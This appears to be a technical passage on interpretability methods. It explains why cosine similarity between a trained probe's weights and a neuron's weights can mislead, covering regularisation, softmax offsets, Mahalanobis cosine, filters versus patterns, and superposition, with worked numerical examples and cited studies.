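Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to keep a probe from fitting noise. The most common version is ridge regression, which adds λ‖v‖² to the average squared error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take inputs with a mean of zero and a target of w·x. The loss is lowest where its gradient is zero:

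Σ(v − w) + λv = 0

Solving for v gives

v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw

If the inputs are uncorrelated, this multiplies each of the neuron's weights by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance of that input, so the less an input varies, the larger the fraction of its weight it loses. If the target is the activation and the inputs are Gaussian, every weight is also multiplied by E[φ′(z)], which doesn't change the weights' sizes relative to each other.

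The tilt can be large while barely changing the predictions. Suppose the two inputs have variances of 1 and 0.0001, the neuron's weights are (1, 1), and λ is 0.1. Ridge regression gives (0.909, 0.001). The cosine with the neuron's weights is only 0.71, but the head's predictions correlate with the pre-activation at 0.99995, because the second input varies too little to have much effect. Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the data vary along it, would be close to 1.

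Stopping training early has much the same effect as an explicit penalty. Suppose the researcher starts from zero weights and uses gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the head's weights are about (1, 0.01), and the cosine is again 0.71. The second weight needs roughly 230,000 steps to reach 0.9. Few researchers would train for that long, because the loss curve would look flat for nearly all of that time.

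Standardising the inputs solves the problem in this example. Both variances become 1, so the penalty shrinks both weights equally, and the cosine is 1 after converting the weights back to the original coordinates. But standardising each entry separately doesn't help when the low-variance direction is a combination of entries, such as the difference between two entries that nearly always move together.

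In the extreme case, a direction has no variance, so the gradient of the prediction error along it is exactly zero and plain gradient descent never changes the head's weights in that direction. The trained head keeps whatever component its random starting weights had there. A penalty shrinks this component towards zero, and starting from zero avoids it, but neither depends on the neuron's weights in that direction. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, can move the weights along the direction, but only as a side effect of the rescaling.

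The three-to-one example shows how much the starting point can matter. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at (0.337, −0.02, 1.011), almost exactly the neuron's weights. This is partly luck, because the neuron's weights already have nearly the same three-to-one ratio as the data. Starting from (1, 0, 0), it ends at (1.237, −0.02, 0.711), which has a cosine of 0.75 with the neuron's weights. Both heads make the same prediction for every input in the data. Exact duplicates of a feature also allow different weights to give the same predictions.

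Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a similar dependence in cosines between learned embeddings. In some regularised linear models the cosines weren't unique, and in others the regularisation implicitly controlled them. A reported cosine between a head and a neuron should therefore come with the penalty, the starting weights and the length of training, since any of these can change the cosine while leaving the predictions nearly the same.

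### Heads that choose between bins

A head can also predict which of several bins an activation falls into, such as low, medium or high. A language model that reports an activation as a single number token does something similar, because it chooses between tokens. Such a head has one row of weights, rₖ, and one constant, cₖ, for each bin. It gives bin k the score rₖ·x + cₖ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

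pₖ = exp(rₖ·x + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ·x + cⱼ)

In this formula, Σⱼ means a sum over all the bins. Adding the same vector d to every row adds d·x to every score. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(d·x), which cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same for every input, even though the directions of the rows have changed.

For a neuron with input weights w = (1, −1), the three versions of the head below give identical probabilities. Each has one row for high activations and one for low activations.

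| Subtracted from both rows | High row | Low row | Cosine between the rows | Cosine of the high row with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | 1 | −1 |

Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that this is possible in general. For any softmax classifier and any two of its label vectors (the rows, in a head like this one), another model gives the same probabilities for all inputs and labels but has a cosine of 1 or −1 between the two vectors. Her proof is about comparing label vectors with each other, but a comparison with a neuron's weights is even less constrained, because the right choice of d can turn any one row into any vector, including w and −w.

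The usual fix is to subtract the average row from every row before computing cosines. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) did this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, for probes that predicted whether each square of an Othello board was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. The probes were trained on a transformer that had learned to play the game. They centred the weights because a softmax probe can carry a constant offset that doesn't affect its output. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also assumes centred label vectors, and for part of its analysis it measures the other vectors relative to that of one reference label.

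How much the offset matters in practice again depends on the starting weights. The gradients of the rows add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the rows. A head therefore stays centred if it starts from zero, but random starting weights leave it with a random offset unless a penalty removes it.

Centring doesn't make every row comparable with w, however. Suppose the bins have centres mₖ and the head works by finding the centre nearest to the pre-activation. It can do this with the rows

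rₖ = κ·mₖ·w

and suitable constants, where κ sets how sharply the head distinguishes neighbouring bins. For centres of 1, 2 and 3, the rows are κw, 2κw and 3κw. After centring they are −κw, 0 and κw. The low row has a cosine of −1 with the neuron's weights and the high row has a cosine of 1. The middle row is zero and has no cosine at all. In a trained head it would contain a little noise, and its cosine with w would be close to random even though the head has copied the neuron perfectly.

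It is better to compare w with the differences between rows, because any offset cancels out. In this example, subtracting a lower row from a higher one always gives a vector that points exactly along w. Nielsen and Grivas (2026) give a related reason for using differences in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*. They show that the cosines between all differences of label vectors determine which rankings of the labels a softmax model can produce, while the cosines between the label vectors themselves don't. Their poster includes two models with identical cosines between label vectors, one of which can never rank the third class first.

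Even centred cosines are a poor guide to probabilities. Nielsen shows that two labels can have centred vectors with a low cosine and still both get a high probability on the same inputs, and that fixing the vectors' lengths doesn't make the cosine a reliable guide. A researcher therefore can't infer from dissimilar rows that a head treats two bins as unrelated.

A head with a separate sigmoid output for each threshold, such as "above 1" and "above 2", avoids the offset problem. A sigmoid computes each probability from one score alone, so adding a vector to a row changes the head's predictions. Nielsen and Grivas show that, for sigmoid classifiers, the pairwise cosines do determine which combinations of labels are possible. The researcher can compare each row with w directly. However, a linear head can perfectly predict whether the neuron is above each threshold, so the weights can grow without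 limit, as they do for the head that predicts whether a neuron is active. The researcher therefore needs a penalty and has to check how far it tilts the rows.

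## Measuring how similar two weight vectors are

Suppose both vectors are in the same coordinates and the head was trained in a way that can recover the neuron's weights. Comparing the vectors then gives a number, and premise 3 is that this number can be used to distinguish a functional match from a chance one. Cosine similarity, the usual choice, can fail here because unrelated vectors sometimes have higher cosines than expected, and because the formula doesn't depend on which inputs the network receives.

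### How large a cosine chance can produce

If a head's weights v point in a random direction in d dimensions, their cosine with a neuron's input weights w has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The best match in a whole layer will be higher. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and the largest of that many random cosines is typically about 0.13 and exceeds 0.15 in roughly one search out of twenty. By this estimate, even a cutoff of 0.2, which some work on Othello-playing models uses, would let through very few chance matches.

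Trained weights don't point in random directions, though. Penalties and early stopping keep a probe's weights close to the directions in which its inputs vary most, and the network's own training may have moved the neuron's weights towards the same directions. There may be few such directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for its activations from Llama-3.3-70B, although each vector had 8,192 entries. Cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.011 in 8,192 dimensions and 0.1 in 100, so a cosine of 0.1 could be nine standard deviations above zero or only one. If the vectors were confined to 50 dimensions, the largest of 3,072 random cosines would be nearly 0.5.

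Weight vectors may also share a component. If a quarter of every vector's squared length lies along one shared direction, otherwise unrelated vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.25.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) addresses the same problem for attention heads (the components of a transformer's attention layers, not prediction heads). In GPT-2 small, an attention head's weights span 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. The similarity score is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, with a maximum of 64. Two random subspaces would score 64²/768 on average, or about 5.3, so the paper compares its scores with a reference distribution from random subspaces. By the same reasoning, the plane spanned by a gated neuron's two input vectors contains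 on average 2/768, or about 0.3%, of a random weight vector's squared length.

One attention head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small had high similarity scores with many later heads. A high score for a pair may only mean that one member is similar to almost everything, and comparison with random subspaces can't rule this out. A researcher comparing a prediction head with a neuron therefore needs baselines from the network itself.

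One baseline is the head's cosine similarity with every other neuron in the layer. If several hundred neurons resemble the head more than the target does, the match isn't specific to the target. A second baseline compares the target with heads trained to predict other neurons, which shows whether trained heads in general tend to resemble it. Both take little compute, since the other neurons' weights are already in the model file and linear heads train quickly.

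Retraining the head on fresh data, with new starting weights, shows how high a cosine the researcher can expect. Suppose each retrained head is the sum of a common direction and its own independent error. If two retrained heads have a cosine of p with each other, each has a cosine of about √p with the common direction. For p = 0.64 this is 0.8, so a cosine of 0.78 with the neuron's weights would be nearly as high as the training data allow. The same 0.78 would be a real mismatch if the retrained heads had a cosine of 0.99 with each other.

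### Directions in which the data do not vary

Even when the cosine is far above every baseline, the head's output may not track the neuron's pre-activation. For example, if the neuron's input weights are (3, 0, 1) and the head's weights are (3, 1, 0), their cosine is 0.9. If the first input is constant and the other two vary independently, the pre-activation changes only with the third input and the head's output only with the second, so the two are uncorrelated. If the third input instead always fell by as much as the second rose, the correlation between the pre-activation and the head's output would be −1.

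A constant input could get a large weight because it acts like an extra bias. If two units both use it to set a threshold, their weight vectors will look similar even if the units respond to entirely different things.

The example is extreme, but the same problem can occur at any cosine below 1. If two weight vectors aren't multiples of each other, moving the input in some direction raises one weighted sum while lowering the other. If the data varied only along that direction, the two outputs would have a correlation of −1.

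Cosine can also understate how similar the outputs of two weight vectors are. In the ridge example, the cosine was 0.71, but the predictions correlated almost perfectly with the pre-activation. Both errors arise because cosine gives all directions equal importance, while a weight affects the output only if its input varies.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ:

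cos_Σ(v, w) = vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

In the false match, the first input has a variance of 0 and the others have a variance of 1. The numerator is therefore 0·(3·3) + 1·(1·0) + 1·(0·1) = 0, so the similarity is also 0.

The name can be confusing because the better-known Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse matrix, Σ⁻¹. That distance compares data points, and a gap between two points counts for less in directions where the data are more spread out. A difference between two weight vectors, however, has more effect in directions where the inputs vary more.

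The Mahalanobis cosine also does not depend on the choice of coordinates, as long as both vectors and the covariance use the same ones. In the ridge example, standardising the inputs and converting both weight vectors to match raises the plain cosine from 0.71 to 0.99995, although neither the head nor the neuron has changed. The Mahalanobis cosine is 0.99995 both before and after. In general, it equals the plain cosine after whitening, a transformation that makes the inputs uncorrelated and gives them all a variance of 1.

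### How well the measure predicts the transfer of probes

The best evidence for Mahalanobis cosine in language models comes from comparisons between probes. In the truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, or honest answers from dishonest ones. Their ten datasets covered five kinds of truth, such as logical and fictional truth, and five kinds of lying, including answers a model changed to please the user. They tested each probe on the other datasets.

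They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For each pair of datasets, they compared this score with the similarity between the tested probe and a probe trained directly on the new dataset. They measured similarity with Mahalanobis cosine, which is weighted by the covariance of the new data, and with plain cosine. A linear fit to Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for plain cosine. In simulations with five other data distributions, R² was at least 0.95 for Mahalanobis cosine and as low as 0.01 for plain cosine.

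*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeats the test with three models and 24 datasets, adding gender classification and general language benchmarks such as sentiment and topic classification. The figures below are R² values for predicting AUROC on the new dataset.

| Model and type of dataset | Mahalanobis cosine | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
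| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The fit was also above 0.96 at three other layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The fit depended on the whole covariance matrix. With only the variance of each input, R² for Llama-3.3-70B fell to 0.438 on the truthfulness datasets and 0.002 on the general benchmarks, no better than plain cosine. Standardising each input separately therefore cannot replace the full measure.

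The follow-up paper also proves why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average outputs for the two classes, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are equally common and the outputs within each class are normally distributed, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best possible probe separates the classes widely, the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe is close to

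s / √(4 + s²)

At s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.45, and at s = 2 they rise to 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, except near the top.

When the two classes are equally common, the expression s/√(4 + s²) in the second formula is exactly the correlation between the probe's output and the class label. The close fit therefore relates two measures of how well a probe separates the new classes. This makes the measure a trustworthy guide to how a probe will perform, but it also suggests that the measure contains little information beyond performance.

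Ying and colleagues identify several conditions under which the straight line breaks down:

| Condition | R² | Data |
|---|---|---|
| The covariance includes only variation within each class | 0.83 | Language model activations |
| The reference probe is the difference between the class averages | 0.79 | Language model activations |
| Even the best probe separates the classes poorly | 0.666 | Simulated |
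| One class is much rarer than the other in some datasets | 0.84 | Simulated |

Two of these conditions are likely to arise with neurons. Many neurons are active on only a small share of tokens, so the classes are very unequal in size for a head that predicts whether such a neuron is active. In the simulations, the rarer class made up between 0.4% and 50% of the examples, and the line became steeper as the classes became less equal. The same Mahalanobis cosine would therefore correspond to different AUROC values for a rarely active neuron and a frequently active one. Within-class covariance is a particularly poor choice for neurons that act like switches, because it leaves out the difference between the active and inactive clusters, which is most of what a head for such a neuron detects.

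Both papers compared probes only with other probes, not with a neuron's weights, and the follow-up lists MLP features as untested. Its theory also uses the best probe for the new data as the reference, but a neuron's input weights need not be the best probe for any label a person would choose. They are by definition the best probe for the neuron's own pre-activation, but in that case relating similarity to accuracy doesn't require a theorem.

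### Why the measure repeats the accuracy score

The covariance between the head's linear output, v·x, and the neuron's weighted sum, w·x, is vᵀΣw. The variances of the two outputs are vᵀΣv and wᵀΣw. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives a correlation, and this is exactly the formula for the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ(v, w) = correlation of v·x and w·x

The constants c and b don't matter, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. A researcher can compute the measure without estimating Σ by running the head and the neuron on the same inputs and correlating the results.

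If a head predicts the pre-activation by least squares, its R² on the training data is the square of this correlation. A Mahalanobis cosine of 0.95 on those data therefore means only that the head explains 90% of the variance in the pre-activation, which the researcher already knew. For example, the head that ignored the third input because it was always three times the first has a Mahalanobis cosine of 1 with the neuron, even though its plain cosine is 0.32.

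The Mahalanobis cosine is slightly more informative when the head predicts the activation, because accuracy then depends partly on the nonlinearity. The best linear head for the earlier neuron that fires on 2% of inputs predicts poorly, even though its Mahalanobis cosine of 1 shows that its direction is right. In the earlier example with two non-Gaussian inputs, the head fits the activation by departing from the neuron's weighted sum, so its output correlates with the activation at 0.95 but with the pre-activation at only 0.83.

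Even when the Mahalanobis cosine is high, the head can also be wrong about which inputs activate a rarely active neuron. Suppose the head's output and the pre-activation are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9. Only a little under 60% of the inputs with the highest 2% of pre-activations would also be in the highest 2% of the head's outputs. The correlation averages over all inputs, and this neuron is inactive on most of them.

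So plain cosine depends partly on directions that the data don't use, while Mahalanobis cosine on the training data mostly repeats the accuracy score. Plain cosine is the special case of Mahalanobis cosine in which Σ is the identity matrix, so it equals the correlation that the head and the neuron would have if the inputs were uncorrelated and equally variable. No real network receives such inputs, and whether inputs count as equally variable depends on the coordinates.

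A possible solution is to use a covariance matrix from new data, which Ying and colleagues did for their probes. The table below shows this calculation for the head that ignores the third input. The neuron's weights are (0.34, −0.02, 1.01) and the head's are (3.37, −0.02, 0). The first two inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

| Third input | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|
| Always three times the first | 1.00 |
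| Three times the first, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.96 |
| Three times the first, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3 | 0.74 |
| Independent of the first, with a standard deviation of 3 | 0.11 |

New data show the difference only if they break the pattern the head relies on. On a fresh sample of the same kind of text, the value would still be 1. The value on new data also still measures accuracy, because it equals the correlation between the head's output and the pre-activation on those data. Running the head on the new data is just as easy and also reveals errors that a correlation misses, such as a wrong scale.

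The weights are still useful for choosing the new data. After the two vectors are scaled to fit each other as well as possible on the old data, their difference shows which inputs would make the head and the neuron disagree. Here the difference is (3.03, 0, −1.01), so the researcher should look for texts on which the third input is not three times the first. If the network never receives such inputs, the difference in weights does not affect prediction in practice.

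Agreement in prediction is also weak evidence of how the network uses a direction. In the truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues found directions that identified true statements across all their domains. When they adjusted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along one of these general directions, the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones fell slightly. Adjusting them along domain-specific directions raised that preference slightly on average. The effects were opposite even though all the probes were accurate on their own data, but the test covered only factual questions.

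### Weights and the patterns they detect

Some mismatches arise because the researcher has compared two different kinds of vector. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish the weights a decoder uses to extract a signal (an extraction filter) from the pattern that the signal produces in the data (an activation pattern).

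In their simplest example, one recording channel contains a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second channel contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The signal appears only in the first channel, so its pattern is (1, 0). The second channel gets as much weight as the first because it cancels the interference, so a large weight doesn't show that a channel contains the brain signal.

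In a second example, the misleading weight is the larger one. Two classes of recordings differ on average only in the first channel, but noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), although the pattern is again (1, 0). The second channel alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label, but using it with the first raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

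For a linear head, the pattern follows from the weights and the covariance matrix:

pattern = Σv / variance of v·x

*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* gives a version for decoders with several outputs, which replaces the single variance with a covariance matrix. With one output, dividing by the variance changes only the pattern's length, so it doesn't affect the cosine. The study uses the absolute values of the patterns, partly because their signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled. With neurons, the researcher should keep the sign, because it distinguishes inputs that raise the activation from inputs that lower it.

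A neuron's input weights are a filter, like the weights of a trained head. They show how the neuron combines its inputs, and some of them may be there only to cancel interference. So the researcher should compare them with the head's weights, not its pattern. It is easy to use a pattern by accident, because a common way to build a probe is to subtract the average input for one class from the average input for the other. If the classes are "neuron active" and "neuron inactive" and the inputs are Gaussian, this gives the neuron's pattern. For a neuron with weights (1, −1) in the heartbeat example, such a probe would point along (1, 0) and have a cosine of 0.71 with the neuron's weights. With the weights (1, 2) from the second example, the cosine would be 0.45.

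The gap can be wider in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) trained 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models, on activations the models produce while reasoning step by step. Each probe predicted whether copying an activation vector into another run, in which the model answers directly, would lead to the right answer. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its own pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the difference between class averages was 0.99.

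Those low cosines come from comparing each probe with itself, so they can't be evidence of two different computations. Zero is also the wrong baseline for them, because the dot product of a head's weights with its pattern is proportional to vᵀΣv, which is positive for any head whose output varies. A researcher who compared a neuron's weights with a difference of averages and found a cosine of 0.3 might report a partial match well above chance, even though the covariance of the data alone would produce a positive value.

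Mehrafarin and Konstas also measured how much the weights and patterns changed with the training data. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions of each vector. The median cosine between these versions was 0.82 for the weights in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for the patterns in both models. By the square-root rule, weights with a cosine of 0.82 between repeats could be expected to have a cosine of at most about 0.91 with any fixed vector. Even this limit may be too high, because any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions and so probably shared some errors. A head for a neuron's pre-activation should be more stable, since its target contains no noise.

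The head's pattern and the neuron's can look alike even when their functions differ, because multiplying by Σ enlarges the high-variance directions and shrinks the others. Comparing patterns can therefore mislead, even though patterns are stable and the comparison treats the head and the neuron consistently. Suppose that two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 9 and 1, the head's weights are (1, 3) and the neuron's are (1, −3). The patterns are then (9, 3) and (9, −3), with a cosine similarity of 0.8, although the two weighted sums are uncorrelated.

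| Comparison | Vectors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine of the weights | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.8 |
| Mahalanobis cosine | Same weights, weighted by variance | 0 |
| Plain cosine of the patterns | (9, 3) and (9, −3) | 0.8 |

The outputs are uncorrelated on these data, even though the weights look nearly opposite and the patterns much alike. So patterns that agree at 0.99 across repeated training don't guarantee that the heads make the same predictions.

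The choice of measure matters most for the best matches, which are the ones researchers usually report. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared their subspace score with an older score that also depends on how strongly the weights act in each direction. Over all pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, the two scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs this way itself lowers the correlation, so the drop overstates the disagreement. Still, the two scores would have produced quite different lists of the strongest matches.

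## How distributed representations make the comparison misleading

Any similarity measure compares one direction for the head with one for the neuron. Premise 4 is that these directions contain everything that matters for the prediction. This is always true of a plain neuron in one sense, because its activation depends only on the weighted sum w·x. But the same information may also lie along many other input directions, or the sum may mix several kinds of unrelated information. In either case, a head that predicts the neuron well can have the same cosine with it as a head that predicts it poorly.

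### Composition and superposition

In a distributed representation, many neurons or directions carry information jointly. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that the term covers two different strategies. He illustrates them with an example from Thorpe (1989), in which four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations. A local code has one neuron for each combination, so it needs 16 neurons. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs 8, and two of them fire for a green square. A dense code gives each combination its own pattern over 4 neurons. None of these 4 neurons stands for "green" or "square", and a linear probe can't pick out most of the colours or shapes.

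Olah calls the second strategy composition and treats the dense code as an extreme case of superposition. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Composition does little harm to a comparison of weights, because each feature still has its own direction. Superposition does more harm, because a head that reads one feature also picks up some of the others. Olah sets aside a third, trivial kind of distributed representation, which comes from merely rotating the coordinates. Rotation doesn't affect the comparison, because it turns both sets of weights together and leaves their cosine unchanged.

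*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which made the idea prominent, showed that small ReLU networks can store more features than they have dimensions. The networks switched abruptly between storing features separately and storing them in superposition, and they arranged the overlapping directions in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. According to the paper, it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

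### How far single neurons carry single features

Later studies of language models differ on how useful the single neuron is as a unit. According to a 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, neurons are often polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things), and researchers have increasingly turned to directions and curved surfaces in the activations instead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. In random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons were much harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Another comparison, with 100 of each, gave the same result.

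Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb form almost perfectly, and circuits of sparse-autoencoder features needed to be about as large. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output.

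These findings are compatible. A small set of neurons can perform a function even if each neuron also has other functions, and a grammatical distinction represented by 200 neurons is still distributed. A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a rotation can make every neuron polysemantic while the features stay at right angles, and that random starting weights can put several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They find no measurement of how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

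Even a neuron that responds to one thing may combine several directions. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies MLPs trained on clustered data, which are far simpler than language models. Many of their neurons specialise in one cluster, and a substantial fraction of these fire mostly on that cluster. But a specialised neuron's weights combine two directions, one for the cluster's average position and one for the property that predicts the answer within the cluster. If the two directions are at right angles and the neuron weights them equally, a probe that has learned only one of them will have weights with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the neuron's.

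Larger models may also spread the same information over more neurons. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detect French text in the Pythia models. Removing one of these neurons raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, possibly because other neurons in the larger model carry much the same signal.

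### Several inputs that carry the same signal

When the input contains duplicated information, a head can predict a neuron perfectly and still have a low cosine with its weights. Suppose 25 entries of the input always have the same value and the neuron uses only the first, so its weights are (1, 0, …, 0). A head with a weight of 1/25 on each entry makes the same predictions, but its cosine with the neuron's weights is 0.2. It is also the shortest weight vector that makes these predictions, with a squared length of 0.04 instead of 1. Ridge regression and gradient descent from zero both find this direction because the input never varies along the differences between the copies, so neither method puts any weight there.

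The cosine between the two vectors is 1/25 divided by the head's length of 1/5, or 0.2. With k copies it is

cosine = (1/k) / (1/√k) = 1/√k

In 768 dimensions, a cosine similarity of 0.2 is more than five standard deviations above chance, but most researchers would probably take it for a weak resemblance, not a perfect copy. The Mahalanobis cosine would be 1, because the predictions agree.

Exact copies are rare, but near-copies have a similar effect. Suppose the shared signal has a variance of 1 and each of the 25 entries has its own independent noise with a variance of 0.01. The neuron's pre-activation now includes the noise in the first entry, so a head trained by plain least squares recovers the neuron's weights exactly. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the cosine between the head's weights and the neuron's is only 0.58, even though the head's predictions have a correlation of 0.996 with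 the pre-activation.

### Neurons whose outputs overlap

A head on the later residual stream faces a different problem. Suppose that it has to read out a neuron that writes along (1, 0), while a second neuron writes along (0.6, 0.8). If their activations are a₁ and a₂ and nothing else is in the stream, the head receives

a₁(1, 0) + a₂(0.6, 0.8) = (a₁ + 0.6a₂, 0.8a₂)

A head with the first neuron's output weights, (1, 0), returns a₁ + 0.6a₂. When the first neuron is inactive and the second has an activation of 2, this head predicts 1.2 instead of 0. The only linear head that is always right has the weights (1, −0.75), because −0.75 × 0.8a₂ cancels 0.6a₂. Its cosine with the first neuron's output weights is 0.8 rather than 1 because of the second neuron's output weights, not because of any inaccuracy in the head.

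*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) describes the same geometry for features such as "cat" and "happy". Each feature has a representation vector, which it adds to the activations, and a probe vector, which reads the feature from them. The representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" can overlap as long as each feature's probe vector is at right angles to the other's representation vector.

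Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's representation vector and probe vector can be almost perpendicular. Their construction starts with nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each feature plus two extras. Adding λ times the first extra vector to a feature's starting vector gives its representation, and adding λ times the second gives its probe. If the starting vectors are exactly perpendicular and λ is 3, each feature's probe has a cosine of 0.1 with its own representation. Any two features' representations have a cosine of 0.9, but each probe still responds only to its own feature. A researcher who relied on cosines would wrongly conclude that the features were nearly identical and that the probes didn't work.

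Such extreme cases need long vectors. For an exact readout with weights v of a neuron with output weights u, the dot product v·u is 1, so the cosine is

cosine = 1 / (‖v‖‖u‖)

In the two-neuron example, the head's length is 1.25 and the cosine is 1/1.25. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have lengths near 1 and the error is small, each probe must nearly equal its feature's representation. A penalty on large weights can therefore make a readout head look better than it is. The penalty shortens the head and, when the neurons' activations are uncorrelated, turns it towards the output weights, so the cosine rises as the predictions get worse.

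Output weights are a pattern in Haufe and colleagues' sense, so comparing them with the head's pattern avoids the mismatch. If a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated, the pattern of the head (1, −0.75) points exactly along (1, 0). But a researcher learns little about the head from this match, because the pattern of any least-squares head points along the covariance between the stream and the activation, which can be calculated without training a head.

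### Neurons that respond to several features

When a neuron is polysemantic, a poor head can get the same cosine as the perfect head in the first example. Suppose the neuron's weights are the sum of k orthogonal feature directions of length 1. A head that has learned only one of these features has a dot product of 1 with the neuron's weights, whose length is √k, so the cosine is again 1/√k. With 25 features it is 0.2, the same as for the perfect head spread over 25 duplicates.

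| Head | Cosine with the neuron's weights | Share of the pre-activation's variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads its weight over 25 copies of the neuron's one input | 0.2 | 100% |
| Has learned one of the neuron's 25 features, and all 25 vary equally and independently | 0.2 | 4% |
| Has learned one of the 25 features, and only that one varies in the data | 0.2 | 100% |

Accuracy distinguishes the first row from the second, but neither accuracy nor cosine distinguishes the first from the third. The third row could arise if a neuron responds to French text and 24 other features, and the researcher trains the head only on French and English news articles that contain none of the other 24. The head would be perfectly accurate on this data but would fail as soon as any of those features appeared.

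The number of features, k, is hard to determine by inspection. Shi and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who looked at the texts that most activated individual neurons and found that random directions produced coherent-looking patterns about as often as trained neurons did. So a researcher who has found one plausible description of a neuron can't assume that k is 1.

### When features outnumber dimensions

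An exact readout exists for two neurons in two dimensions, but usually not for three. Suppose three neurons write in a plane along directions 120 degrees apart, with output weights of length 1. When only one of the other neurons fires, with an activation of 1, a head along the first neuron's output weights returns −0.5 instead of 0. No linear head can cancel the interference from both other neurons and still detect the first.

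If the three activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear head for each neuron is that neuron's output weights scaled by two-thirds. Its cosine with those weights is 1, but it explains only two-thirds of the variance. This is the reverse of the earlier result, in which the readout was exact but its cosine was 0.8.

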